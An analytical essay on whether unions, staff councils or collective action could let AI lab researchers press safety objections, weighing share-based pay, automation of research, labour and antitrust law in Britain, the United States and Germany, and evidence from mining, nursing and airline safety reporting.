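A successful union may increase departures if it makes leaving easier. Until the mid-1970s, a baseball club could keep a player by renewing his contract year after year. In 1975 the players' union brought a grievance on behalf of two pitchers, and an arbitrator ruled that a club could renew only once. Players then won the right to offer themselves to other clubs after a period of service, and their average pay roughly tripled in five years. The grievance procedure increased players' power by making it easier for them to leave. AI staff who used a union to remove lifetime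 gag clauses or non-compete terms would also make leaving easier, which might raise attrition.

A national matching scheme assigns each hospital resident to a training programme for several years, and few are in a position to leave early. Quits are therefore a poor measure of whether a residents' union has achieved anything, as they would be at an AI developer in the months before a stock market listing. Doctors are also used to arguing about harm to others, since fatigue and short staffing endanger patients. But these are also problems with the doctors' own working conditions, and a researcher who objects to a military contract has no equivalent complaint about hers.

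None of these cases gives a clean estimate of how a union affects quits. All major league players and nearly all pilots at large American airlines are in bargaining units, so there is no similar non-union group to compare them with. Quitting in the usual sense hardly applies to screenwriters, because their jobs end when the project does.

Comparisons with writers and pilots are more useful for judging AI researchers' bargaining power. Studios could not easily replace the writers during their 148-day strike in 2023 because the Writers Guild of America covered nearly everyone who wrote professionally for American film and television. Airlines cannot replace pilots quickly because the law requires licences and training on each type of aircraft. AI researchers are hard to replace because much of what they know about failed experiments and discarded data never appears in papers or code.

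But the people with this knowledge work at several companies, and no union covers them all. If DeepMind's staff went on strike, OpenAI's would carry on working. Google would come under pressure to settle sooner than a film studio whose competitors had also shut down, and might settle quickly. The strike would also help a rival, which would trouble strikers who think that rival is less careful.

### Shares as a reason to keep quiet

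Shares keep an objector in her job, but they also mean she can lose money if she wins the argument. If a researcher holds $3 million in shares and a delayed release would lower the price by 2 per cent, winning a delay would cost her $60,000. If she would pay only $50,000 to have her concern met, she is better off losing. Her colleagues face a similar loss, so they have a reason to hope that she drops the matter, and a staff representative who presses for the delay is asking voters to accept that loss.

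The conflict grows with the size of the holding. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion column, puts each founder's stake at about $20 billion, so a 2 per cent fall would cost each of them $400 million. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but this only partly removes the conflict, because someone who wants to fund good causes also wants the shares to be worth more.

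Owning shares can also make staff more cautious. Suppose that releasing the model without further tests carries a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would halve the share price. The expected loss is 2.5 per cent, more than the 2 per cent cost of waiting, so a selfish shareholder should support the delay. But the share price gives her a reason to object only if the company would pay for the harm. Many of the most important safety objections concern harm it would not pay for, such as damage that victims could never trace to its model or that spread slowly across the whole industry.

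Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. In August, Axios reported that Dario Amodei worried that people were joining for the wrong reasons. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports that interviewers ask candidates how they would react if Anthropic gave up on advanced AI because of the danger, leaving its shares worthless. One anonymous candidate wrote that they would not be happy, though nobody has verified the account. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, also covered the interview question.

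The interview question may put off people who care only about money, but a candidate who badly wants the job can easily guess the right answer. The loss in the question is also hypothetical. An employee who relied on the value of her shares to buy a house, and can check their price every morning, may answer differently.

Anthropic's listing in November made these incentives visible. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes a report in The New York Times that nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, but that there is little euphoria inside the company. Other counts of the staff are much lower, and many employees cannot yet sell their shares because of vesting conditions and staged limits on sales.

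Once researchers can sell their shares, their wealth may make them less willing to put up with decisions they dislike. A researcher with $200,000 in savings might tolerate such a decision for another $500,000 a year, but someone with $10 million may want far more to tolerate the same one. In the model, *e* falls as a researcher's shares vest, because she can then keep them if she leaves, and wealth raises *k*. Both changes make her more likely to quit over an unmet objection. Developers that have relied on shares to keep people may then need better channels for objections much more than before.

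The listing also gave employees a formal role in running the company. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on "certain limited matters" and no right to the company's value. The founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors.

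Employees whose votes have no money attached also hold ordinary shares as part of their pay, so they still have a financial conflict of interest when they vote on safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If the trustees tried to slow a release, the employees' votes could help to defeat them. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some Anthropic staff are interested in organising because they worry about corporate governance that would centralise power.

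Staff may also keep quiet because of a company's culture. Former Anthropic employees told NDTV's columnist that it was hard to contradict the prevailing view on existential risk when talking with colleagues. A researcher who thought the company was too cautious or was worrying about the wrong danger might therefore not say so, even if she owned no shares.

A developer could reduce the financial conflict by paying its release reviewers in cash instead of shares, so that they would lose nothing if a delay lowered the share price. But they would also have no shares to give up by leaving, so the company would have to keep them with higher pay, better work or a real chance of changing decisions.

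### Automation and bargaining power

Lovely and Alexander both expect researchers to lose their leverage as AI takes over their work. Anthropic has told investors that it is working towards automating that work. According to Mowshowitz, its core business plan is to have its models build better models, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that AI cannot yet build better models by itself. In late 2026, the company still depended on human researchers but was spending heavily to reduce that dependence.

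How quickly researchers' leverage falls depends on which tasks AI takes over. Suppose AI can do three-quarters of a developer's research. If the other quarter can wait, a strike reduces the company's research output by only a quarter. If it includes something essential, such as choosing which experiments to run, a strike stops all the research, and would still do so if AI did 95 per cent of the work but not that task. In that case, researchers keep their leverage until AI can do the last essential task, and then lose it suddenly.

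Liguori made a similar point to Steinhorn when she imagined a strike by the people behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT. She said these systems need constant maintenance and the companies could not withstand a strike. She may be right for now, but developers are eager to automate that sort of work.

Some researchers will lose their leverage before others. 宁明亮Seerning argues that very high pay goes to whoever works at the industry's narrowest bottleneck, and that the premium moves when the bottleneck does, even if the person's ability has not changed. There are signs of this in China, where recruiters see fewer companies still pre-training their own models while commercial uses of AI grow fast, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, relayed by ChinaTechNews. A pre-training specialist could therefore lose leverage even if her job is never automated.

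Safety testers might gain leverage for a time. Anthropic warns in its filing that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reported. A shortage of testers would give management a reason to listen to them only if releases had to wait for their approval, since the company could otherwise go ahead without it. Testers would therefore gain more from a written rule that no model goes out without a completed evaluation than from a pay rise.

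Hollywood writers won terms of this kind in 2023, while studios still needed their work. Their agreement barred studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. It ran for less than three years, so the Writers Guild had to defend those terms again in 2026. AI researchers' work is changing faster, so they would be unwise to rely on a contract that could expire just as they become replaceable. A law or a permanent governance rule would protect them for longer.

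People who choose between employers have some influence over them, but only while companies are competing for staff. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected why they did so. "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it," he said. The practice helps Anthropic, but it also gives the rejected company an explanation, which a resignation often does not.

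Automation could eventually lower attrition by reducing researchers' outside offers, even while their objections go unmet. Suppose AI makes the mild objector less valuable. Managers no longer fear losing her, so *p* falls from 0.7 to 0.1, and staying is worth $2.55 million. Her outside offer also falls, from $2.8 million to $2.5 million. If her current pay and shares hold up, she stays with her objection unmet, and the company's retention figures look as good as before.

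## What staff representatives may legally raise

A developer that badly wants to keep its researchers may listen to almost any demand, but if it refuses one, the law determines whether it must negotiate and whether it can dismiss staff who strike. Staff might demand, for example, that a model not be released until it passes an outside test. A company in Britain, the United States or Germany can agree to this, but none of the three countries requires it to bargain over it. Whether staff could safely strike for the demand depends mainly on how closely they can connect the test with their own working conditions.

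### Winning recognition in Britain

When an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee. According to *Statutory Recognition*, the committee's guide for applications received since 30 October 2026, the employer must have at least 21 workers, and the union must hold a certificate showing that it is independent.

| Step | Working days allowed | What the union needs |
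|---|---|---|
| Written request to the employer | 10, plus 20 if the employer agrees to negotiate | A clear description of the bargaining unit |
| Committee decides whether to accept the application | 10 | At least 10% of the unit as members |
| Settling the bargaining unit | 20 to agree, then 10 for the committee to decide | A unit compatible with effective management |
| Notice of a ballot | 10 | Nothing further |
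| Ballot | 20 | A majority of votes cast |
| Complaints about unfair practices | 5 | No serious breach of its own |
| Agreeing how to bargain | 30, then 20 with the committee's help | Nothing further |

The steps from application to result add up to 75 working days. The DeepMind unions applied on 12 November, so they would have a result in early March 2027 if each step took its full time and the committee extended none. Arguments over how to bargain could then last until mid-May.

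The committee can extend most stages, and disputes over who belongs in the bargaining unit cause delay. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked for recognition on 24 June 2026. The foundation wanted to exclude managers, lawyers and personnel staff, and the committee scheduled a hearing on the dispute for 29 October, more than four months after the request, according to the union's account (Wiki Workers United, *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration*, 2026). British law has no general rule excluding managers, so a research lead at DeepMind could belong to a bargaining unit there if the committee found this compatible with effective management.

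Unions can now win recognition more easily. Since 6 April 2026 a union no longer has to show beforehand that most of the unit probably wants recognition, or win the votes of 40 per cent of the whole unit, according to *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records a ballot that August in which 22 of 54 eligible workers voted for recognition and four voted against. The old 40 per cent rule would have required 22 votes in that unit, and 480 in a unit of 1,200.

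A union that loses cannot apply again for the same unit for three years, and automation may have weakened researchers' leverage by then. The three-year bar also applies if the union withdraws after the committee has accepted its application.

An employer can also block an application if its existing bargaining agreement with another union covers even one worker in the unit. This applies even if the other union is not independent. A developer that set up a friendly staff association early and gave it bargaining rights might block an outside union's application this way. It usually cannot do so after the outside union has made its request, provided that union applies on time. A staff council that has only a right to be consulted should not block an application.

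### What a British union can bargain and strike over

Recognition through the committee obliges the employer to bargain over pay, hours, holidays and anything else both sides agree to include, and to consult the union about training. Google could therefore keep refusing to negotiate over contracts and technologies, as Steinhorn reports it does, and could also refuse to discuss an outside test.

One DeepMind researcher told Fortune that staff might use a union to gain a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on Alphabet's board. Google could grant any of these voluntarily.

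UK staff can strike over more subjects than their employer has to discuss. Striking usually breaks the employment contract, and the employer can sue a union that calls a strike unless the union acted in a "trade dispute". Under section 244 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*, a dispute qualifies if it relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as terms and conditions, dismissals, discipline or the allocation of work, but the list does not include product safety. If the dispute concerns something outside the UK, its outcome must also be likely to affect the UK strikers in one of the listed matters. A strike by London staff over a release decision made in California would have to meet that condition.

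In *British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977), staff who opposed apartheid threatened to stop a Cup Final broadcast that would reach South Africa. The Court of Appeal did not accept that this was a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting members refuse to work on such broadcasts and the BBC had rejected it. The DeepMind organisers' demand for a right to refuse work on moral grounds closely resembles that term.

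In a later shipping case, Universe Tankships, one of the judges warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute simply by asking for a new contract term. Parliament narrowed the definition of a trade dispute in 1982, replacing looser wording with "wholly or mainly". The following year, in Mercury Communications v Scott-Garner, the Court of Appeal held that telephone engineers who refused to connect a private competitor to the network were mainly opposing government policy, although they also feared for their jobs.

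Teachers have had more success in court. In 1993 the Court of Appeal accepted that a boycott of national curriculum tests was mainly about workload. In 2003 the House of Lords ruled for teachers who had refused to teach a disruptive pupil, as reported in Liability Risk and Insurance's *Appeal against teachers’ industrial action dismissed*. According to Thompsons' *P v NASUWT* (2001), the lower court reasoned that because the teachers' contracts required them to follow reasonable instructions, a dispute over whether an instruction was reasonable was a dispute about terms and conditions.

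This reasoning could help a researcher who wants to delay a release. If her manager tells her to certify the model after three days of testing, she and her colleagues can dispute the instruction or the workload. A strike to make the company wait for an outside test would be harder to defend, since its main aim would be to protect the public.

Even in a lawful dispute, the union must hold a postal ballot and give ten days' notice of the strike. At least half of the members entitled to vote must take part in the ballot. The ballot and notice would use up most of the time before a release three weeks away. Parliament has voted to abolish the turnout rule, but in August 2026 the TUC, the federation of British unions, said the government had not yet set a date for the change.

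Employees who take part in a lawful official strike are now protected from unfair dismissal however long the strike lasts, according to the government page *Trade union requirements*. Morgan Lewis' *UK Advances Trade Union Balloting Reforms* (2026) reports that the government has also confirmed that it intends to forbid employers from penalising strikers in other ways. Such a ban could stop a manager from dropping a striker from a release review to punish them.

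An informal group of the kind Scott Alexander proposes would have much less protection in Britain. If union members walk out without their union's backing, the company can usually dismiss them without facing unfair dismissal claims. An individual who refuses a dangerous task may be better protected. In Masiak v City Restaurants (1999), a chef lost his job after refusing to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the law on health and safety dismissals could cover someone who acted to protect the public. A researcher who relied on that case would have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent.

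### Staff councils in Britain

British employees can get a staff council without a union. Under the Information and Consultation of Employees Regulations 2004, an employer with at least 50 employees must negotiate an arrangement for informing and consulting staff if 2 per cent of them, and at least 15 people, ask for one. If DeepMind's London office counted as a separate business with 1,200 employees, a request from 24 of them would be enough.

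If the talks fail, default terms require management to tell the representatives how the company's activities are likely to develop, which could include a planned release. Management must also consult them about threats to jobs and, with the aim of reaching agreement, about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how people work or in their contracts.

A council could therefore expect a real discussion of plans to automate research. It might only receive information about a release, and the employer could withhold even that if disclosing it would seriously harm the business. The Central Arbitration Committee hears complaints but cannot suspend or reverse an employer's decision. An employer that breaks the default terms risks a penalty of up to £75,000.

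### Acting together in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects American employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven non-union workers at an aluminium company who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop without warning.

In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the court took a broad view of the subjects employees may legally raise. Employees at a paper company wanted to hand out a newsletter that opposed a state "right-to-work" provision and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company argued that neither subject involved a dispute with it. The court ruled for the employees because both subjects could affect them as workers, but added that at some point a subject's connection to employees' interests as workers becomes too weak for the law to protect raising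 it.

Two health care cases show roughly when the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who raise concerns about other people's safety. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies the Act, found that it did not protect nursing home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were worried about the patients and not about their own conditions. In 2007 the Board ruled for a Las Vegas nurse whose hospital had dismissed her for publicly criticising its staffing levels, because short staffing made her own job harder as well as endangering patients.

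An open letter that says only that a model could help someone build a weapon has a weak claim to legal protection, because it doesn't mention working conditions. The claim would be stronger if the letter added that testers had a third of the time they needed and expected to be blamed for any harm. The letter need not be mainly about working conditions, as a British strike must be, but it must have a real connection to them.

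Alexander's claim that many safety issues are also workplace issues is therefore true of some of his examples. Whistleblower protection concerns discipline, the staffing of safety teams resembles the Las Vegas nurse's complaint, and automation threatens the researchers' own jobs. But he also lists auditing requirements, which mostly affect what the company may sell. Legal protection tends to be weakest for the demands that would most directly prevent a catastrophe. Alexander concedes in a footnote that fear of AI destroying the world probably would not count as a workplace issue, because a general disaster matters legally only if it would damage working conditions more than everything else.

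The form of a protest also affects whether the law protects it. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind employees around the world were considering "research strikes", in which they would refrain from work expected to significantly improve products such as Gemini. American employees who stay on the job but refuse some of their tasks generally lose legal protection, so they would be safer stopping work altogether. A British union can ballot its members on partial action, though the employer may withhold pay if they take it.

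Publicly attacking the product is another risk. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against workers at the sandwich chain Jimmy John's who had put up posters suggesting that sick employees might be making customers' food. The workers wanted paid sick leave, which was plainly a working condition, but the court held that the posters were disloyal enough for the company to fire those responsible. AI researchers who tell the public that their employer's model is dangerous could face the same argument, even during a genuine dispute about testing time.

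The labour board needs three members to issue decisions, and it had too few for most of 2025, until the Senate confirmed two Republican nominees that December. They joined David Prouty, a Democrat whose term was due to end in August 2026. By tradition, the board overturns a precedent only with three votes, so the older rulings remain the best guide. But a dismissed researcher cannot count on a quick decision, and the board's general counsel decides whether to prosecute her complaint.

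### What an American employer must discuss

An American employer has a duty to bargain only with a union that has majority support in the bargaining unit. A union usually shows this support by winning an election, which the National Labor Relations Board will hold if 30 per cent of the unit show support. The union needs a majority of the votes cast. Most researchers are likely to count as professional employees, whom the board can put in a unit with non-professional staff only if most of the professionals vote to join it.

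The Supreme Court divided bargaining subjects into required and optional ones in NLRB v. Borg-Warner (1958). The company had refused to sign a contract without a clause requiring employees to vote on its last offer before a strike. The court held that the company could propose the clause but could not make it a condition of agreement, because it concerned relations between employees and their union. Each side must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, though neither has to agree. Either side may refuse to discuss any other lawful subject.

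First National Maintenance v. NLRB (1981) is the main obstacle to a contract clause on model releases. A cleaning and maintenance company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its workers there. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract, but did have to bargain over the effects on those workers. The court also said that some decisions, such as "product type and design", affect employment only indirectly. The release of a model falls naturally into that class.

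A union at OpenAI could therefore propose an outside test but could not insist on it to the point of deadlock. It could insist on discussing the testers' workload, their exposure to discipline and probably a right to decline certain assignments. If it won a term giving testers at least 15 working days with a finished model, and company policy barred any release before they reported, the term would delay the launch as well as protect the testers from overwork.

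OpenAI could also voluntarily agree to include the outside test in a union contract. The union could then enforce the clause through arbitration or the courts while the contract lasted. It could not complain to the labour board if OpenAI changed the clause during that time, because the Supreme Court held in 1971 that this remedy covers only subjects on which employers must bargain.

### Researchers whom American law leaves out

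The Act does not protect supervisors. They include anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or whose recommendations on such matters carry real weight. A researcher who leads a team of eight and assigns their work could well be a supervisor, and the company could then dismiss her for joining a strike.

The Act also excludes managers who make company policy. In NLRB v. Yeshiva University (1980), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to professors who effectively decided which courses the university offered, how it graded students and whom it admitted. But the court distinguished them from professionals who only use expert judgement on projects their employer assigns.

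A researcher who designs and runs tests should therefore keep her protection, even if her work is highly skilled, but she may lose it if she sits on a committee that decides whether to release models. The more authority a developer gives her over releases, the more easily it can argue that she is a manager, which creates a difficulty for anyone who wants staff to have more say.

An employee who can see an unreleased model's design can still belong to a union. The board excludes "confidential" employees, but that term mainly covers people who assist executives with labour relations.

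### Company-created councils in the United States

An American developer cannot simply set up a staff council and consult it about working conditions. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to dominate or fund a labour organisation, which the Act defines to include any body that employees take part in and that deals with the employer over working conditions. Congress was trying to stop companies from creating unions they controlled to keep independent ones out.

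The leading case is Electromation (1992). After complaints about its policies, a small manufacturer in Indiana set up five committees of employees and managers to discuss absenteeism, smoking, communication, pay progression and attendance bonuses. Management chose the subjects and could accept or reject their proposals. The National Labor Relations Board found that the committees were labour organisations and that the company had unlawfully dominated them.

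This is a problem for Alexander's argument. If safety testing is a working condition, employees who protest about it are protected, but a company-run council that makes proposals about it may be unlawful. The council is lawful if testing is only a question about the product, but then the protesters are unprotected. A developer could reasonably set up a council on test design that doesn't discuss workload or discipline, though those subjects would be hard to separate from test design in practice.

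A developer could also give the council authority to make management decisions itself. In Crown Cork & Seal (2001), the National Labor Relations Board held that employee committees with such authority were not "dealing with" management. A panel of researchers that could stop a release should therefore be lawful, but its members might count as managers. The "OpenAI Research Council" that Alexander imagines would avoid section 8(a)(2) if employees created, ran and paid for it.

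### A works council in Germany

Employees at a developer's German office could elect a works council if the office had at least five permanent employees. The council would have stronger rights than British representatives on many subjects, and on some it could block the company until they agreed or a conciliation committee ruled. The safety of a product for its users is not one of those subjects. The law on health and safety at work covers employees, so the council could not use it to demand an outside test of the product.

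In a company with more than 100 permanent employees, the council can appoint an economic committee, which management must inform about matters such as production plans. Management might claim that a research office is exempt because its aims are mainly scientific. The committee could ask about a planned release but could not delay it, and managers in Munich might know little about a decision made in San Francisco. The company could sign a voluntary agreement to commission outside tests.

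A German works council could do more to protect people who object. The employer must tell the council its reasons before dismissing anyone, or the dismissal is void. The company also needs the council's agreement, or a ruling, before it introduces technical systems that can monitor staff. Alexander warns potential whistleblowers that companies sometimes count how often each employee opened a leaked document, and a council could demand limits on such records.

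An individual researcher may also be able to refuse work, such as work on a military contract, for reasons of conscience. In 1989 the Federal Labour Court considered the case of doctors at a drug company who had refused to work on a treatment for nausea because they believed armies could use it to keep soldiers fighting in a nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a serious conflict of conscience into account when it assigns work, but can still dismiss the employee if it has no other work for her.

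A German works council may not call a strike, but a union may, though only over matters that a collective agreement can regulate. The right to refuse projects might qualify, while a general demand to stop releasing a model probably would not.

### Agreements between staff at rival companies

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so OpenAI and Anthropic would risk breaking it by promising each other to delay their models. Alexander argues that their staff could make the promise with less risk. Labour does have an antitrust exemption, as he says, but it fits his proposal poorly.

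Unions' exemption from US antitrust law comes mainly from the Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932. In United States v. Hutcheson (1941), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups.

Suppose OpenAI's staff and Anthropic's staff agree that each group will strike if its own employer releases an untested model. They probably meet the second condition, because no company has joined them. It is less certain that they meet the first, which requires them to pursue their own interest. Workers who want more time for testing do so in the usual sense, but a court might decide that workers whose only stated aim is to keep a product off the market do not.

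The exemption weakens further once a company signs an agreement with the union. In United Mine Workers v. Pennington (1965), a small coal company claimed that the union had agreed with large producers to impose the same wages on smaller ones and drive them out of business. The court held that a union may seek the same terms from every employer, but loses the exemption if it promises one group of employers that it will impose those terms on others. OpenAI's staff could thus win a testing clause and Anthropic's staff could separately ask for the same one, but OpenAI could not sign on the condition that the union promise to impose the clause on Anthropic.

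The subject of the agreement also matters. In Jewel Tea, another 1965 case, the court exempted an agreement that stopped Chicago grocers from selling fresh meat in the evening, because it was closely related to butchers' working hours. An agreement on how many days testers have for each model would be similar, but a ban on the looped transformer, Alexander's example, restricts what customers can buy and affects working hours only indirectly.

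Alexander accepts that the legality of his example may depend on how much it looked like "a nod-and-wink deal between Sam and Dario", the two chief executives. If executives used their staff to pass a promise between the companies, a court could treat it as an agreement between the companies. He adds that recognised unions have more exemptions than informal groups, though courts check more closely that the unions keep to workplace matters.

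Alexander also expects any court case to outlast the period that matters, and he has some support for this. Federal courts can rarely stop a strike that grows out of a labour dispute, and in 1982 the Supreme Court applied that limit to dockworkers who had refused to load goods for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. But a successful antitrust claimant can recover three times its losses, which could ruin a small staff association.

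In a related case the same year, the court held that the dockworkers' union had organised an unlawful secondary boycott, even though its motive was political. The same rule could apply to a union at Google if its members opposed Anthropic's conduct and it called a strike to make Google stop supplying Anthropic with computing power.

European competition law has a similar exemption. In Albany (1999), the European Court of Justice held that agreements between unions and employers fall outside the competition rules if their nature and purpose is to improve working conditions. A joint slowdown for public safety would not obviously qualify.

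Employees of rival AI developers could jointly ask Congress to require outside tests, because American antitrust law allows even direct competitors to lobby together. Combining the request with a boycott could break that law. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington had violated it by refusing new cases until the city raised their fees, even though they too were seeking government action.

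### Demands by jurisdiction

In the table, "must" means the employer has a duty to negotiate or consult, and "may" means it can lawfully refuse. "Unprotected" means staff who strike for the demand risk dismissal or legal action. The British column applies to unions that won recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee.

| Demand | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
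| No release until the model passes an outside test | May bargain; strike probably unprotected | May bargain; strike probably unprotected | May bargain; strike probably unprotected |
| End a military contract | May bargain; strike probably unprotected | May bargain; strike probably unprotected | May bargain; strike probably unprotected |
| Minimum time and staffing for tests | Must bargain over working hours, may over the rest; strike protected if mainly about workload | Must bargain over workload; strike protected | Must agree working schedules with the council; may bargain over staffing |
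| Right to refuse projects on moral grounds | May bargain; strike possibly protected | Probably must bargain; a full strike for the clause is protected, refusing single tasks usually is not | May bargain; strike possibly protected; individual claim of conscience |
| Fair hearing before dismissal | May bargain; strike protected | Must bargain; strike protected | Must consult the council before every dismissal |
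| Terms for researchers whose jobs AI takes over | May bargain; must consult a council set up under the 2004 rules; strike protected | Must bargain at least over the effects; strike protected | Must negotiate with the council over major changes |
| Joint limit on models with a rival's staff | May bargain; strike probably unprotected; competition risk if companies join | May bargain; strike probably unprotected; antitrust risk, higher if companies join | May bargain; strike probably unprotected; competition risk if companies join |

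## Whether representation brings safety objections forward in other industries

Miners, nurses and airline pilots have had unions and formal ways to report danger for decades. But few researchers have recorded when a worker first raised a concern, so most of the evidence consists of figures on injuries, inspections and the number of reports, which are easy to misread.

### Why more reports can mean less danger

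Suppose a company's staff notice 100 dangers in a year and report 30. The company then sets up a reporting channel that staff trust and fixes more of what they report. The next year they notice only 80 dangers but report 48 of them. Reports have risen by 60 per cent, even though the workplace is safer, because staff now report 60 per cent of the dangers they notice, up from 30 per cent.

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, dealt with this problem by comparing injuries that a mine can easily leave unreported with injuries that it can't, using data on American underground coal mines from 1993 to 2010. A mine cannot hide a death and would struggle to hide an amputation, but a miner who fears his employer may never mention a sore back. After allowing for differences such as size, age and productivity, she found that union mines had fewer deaths but more reported minor injuries, as would be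 expected if they were safer and their miners also reported more.

| Type of injury | How easily it goes unreported | Rate at union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|---|
| Minor or gradual, such as repetitive strain | Very easily | 35% higher |
| All injuries | Fairly easily | 15% higher |
| Visible injuries from an accident, such as fractures, and deaths | Not easily | 24% lower (95% range 14 to 32%) |
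| Deaths alone | Hardly ever | 65% lower (95% range 29 to 83%) |

Injury totals can make union mines look more dangerous than they were, because the totals rise when miners report more of their injuries. Several studies of the 1970s found more reported injuries at union mines. If unions reduced minor injuries by the same 24 per cent as visible ones, the share of minor injuries that miners reported must have been about 77 per cent higher at union mines than at non-union mines.

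The estimates for deaths are imprecise because there were only 75 at union mines and 278 at the others. Union miners were also older, which may have affected the results. A stricter test compares the same mine with and without a union. Among the 164 mines that changed status, deaths were still much lower in the union years, but the fall in visible injuries was too small to distinguish from chance. Morantz doubts that these mines were typical, since at least half had recently gone through a major disruption, such as a change of owner or a collapse in output. Most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make unions look less effective than they are.

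The union's safety committees carried out their own inspections, accompanied government inspectors and, in extreme cases, could shut down a dangerous section of a mine. But the difference in visible injuries was small until the late 1990s, when it grew to about a third. Morantz thinks this was most likely because the union needed years to train the committees. "It can take a generation to institutionalize a robust safety culture," one union official told her. Researchers who expect AI to take over their jobs within a few years may not have time to build such a culture.

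The difference was also largest at the biggest mines, perhaps because a union at a small mine could not keep an active committee going. A developer with a thousand researchers would have enough people for such a committee.

An AI developer has no close equivalent to a count of deaths. It could instead check, for each serious incident that outsiders would have discovered anyway, whether any employee had warned about it and how far in advance. That would show whether objections were arriving earlier, although most developers would have too few incidents to calculate a reliable rate.

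### Calling in inspectors

Unions also help workers bring in government inspectors. In *Enforcing OSHA*, Weil (1991) compared union and non-union factories' dealings with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety agency. Inspectors were more likely to visit union factories and to have a workers' representative with them. Inspectors also found more violations at union factories and imposed larger penalties. In earlier work on coal mines, which Morantz summarises, Weil found that inspectors gave union mines less time to fix violations and granted them fewer extensions.

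These differences might exist because union workplaces are more dangerous, as Sojourner and Yang point out in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace Safety Enforcement* (2022). They therefore compared workplaces where a union had barely won an election with workplaces where it had barely lost. A few votes either way is close to chance, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. They found that a union victory led to more inspections, more violations cited and higher penalties, and that union representatives attended a larger share of inspections.

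Of all the research on unions and safety, the research on inspections comes closest to showing that unions bring objections forward, because an inspector can act before anyone is hurt. A union representative can also call the inspector without revealing which worker complained.

The benefit of representation depends on having an inspector to call. Neither Britain nor the United States has a regulator that must approve an AI model before its release. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict dangerous ones, so contacting a regulator is more useful for staff representatives there.

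### Nurses and their patients

An AI researcher who objects to a release is mostly protecting strangers. Nurses are therefore a better comparison than miners, because patients bear much of the risk in nursing, while a miner who reports a weak roof is protecting himself and his colleagues.

*Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (Dube, Kaplan and Thompson, 2016) compared California hospitals from 1996 to 2005 on 13 outcomes that depend partly on nursing, such as infections, pressure ulcers and cardiac arrest. Hospitals where nurses had voted for a union did better on 12 of the 13 than hospitals where the vote had failed.

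According to the working paper, Dube and colleagues chose the outcomes in advance, so they could not pick only those that favoured unions. The average improvement was small, about 6 per cent of a standard deviation, and appeared mainly in the year of the vote and the year after. Only two of the 12 improvements were individually statistically significant, even by a fairly lenient test, and most versions of the analysis showed no effect on deaths. Unions lost only 11 of the 50 elections, so the comparison group was small.

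Nurses were more likely to try to unionise at hospitals where care was already getting worse, and the decline may have prompted them to organise. A comparison that ignored this trend would have found almost no benefit from unionising. The study recorded patients' health, not what nurses told their managers, so better staffing or lower turnover could explain the improvement just as well as earlier warnings could.

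Other studies had different results. *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, an earlier Californian study, found that heart attack patients were 5.5 per cent less likely to die in hospitals with unionised nurses, but it did not follow hospitals before and after they unionised. Dube and colleagues also cite a national study of nursing homes, in which unions had no effect on the quality of care, and a study by Gruber and Kleiner, in which nurses' strikes raised deaths by more than 18 per cent.

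Strikes can thus harm the people the strikers want to protect. The same could happen at an AI developer if model testers went on strike and the company released a model without their testing. A strike by the people who build the models would carry much less of this risk.

### The Aviation Safety Action Program, step by step

At American airlines, the employer, the union and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), jointly run a reporting system called the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). It began as a trial for pilots at one airline, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*. The FAA can fine pilots or take away their licences.

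Suppose a captain misunderstands an instruction from air traffic control and climbs to the wrong altitude. No other aircraft is nearby and nobody notices. If she says nothing, she will probably get away with it, but the next crew to misunderstand the same instruction may do so with another aircraft nearby. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) explains what happens if she reports it.

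1. She files a report with the programme's manager at her airline. Mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers can do the same if their group has an agreement with the airline and the FAA.
2. A committee of three reviews the report. One member represents the airline's management, one the union or employee group, and one the FAA. They may interview her and investigate further.
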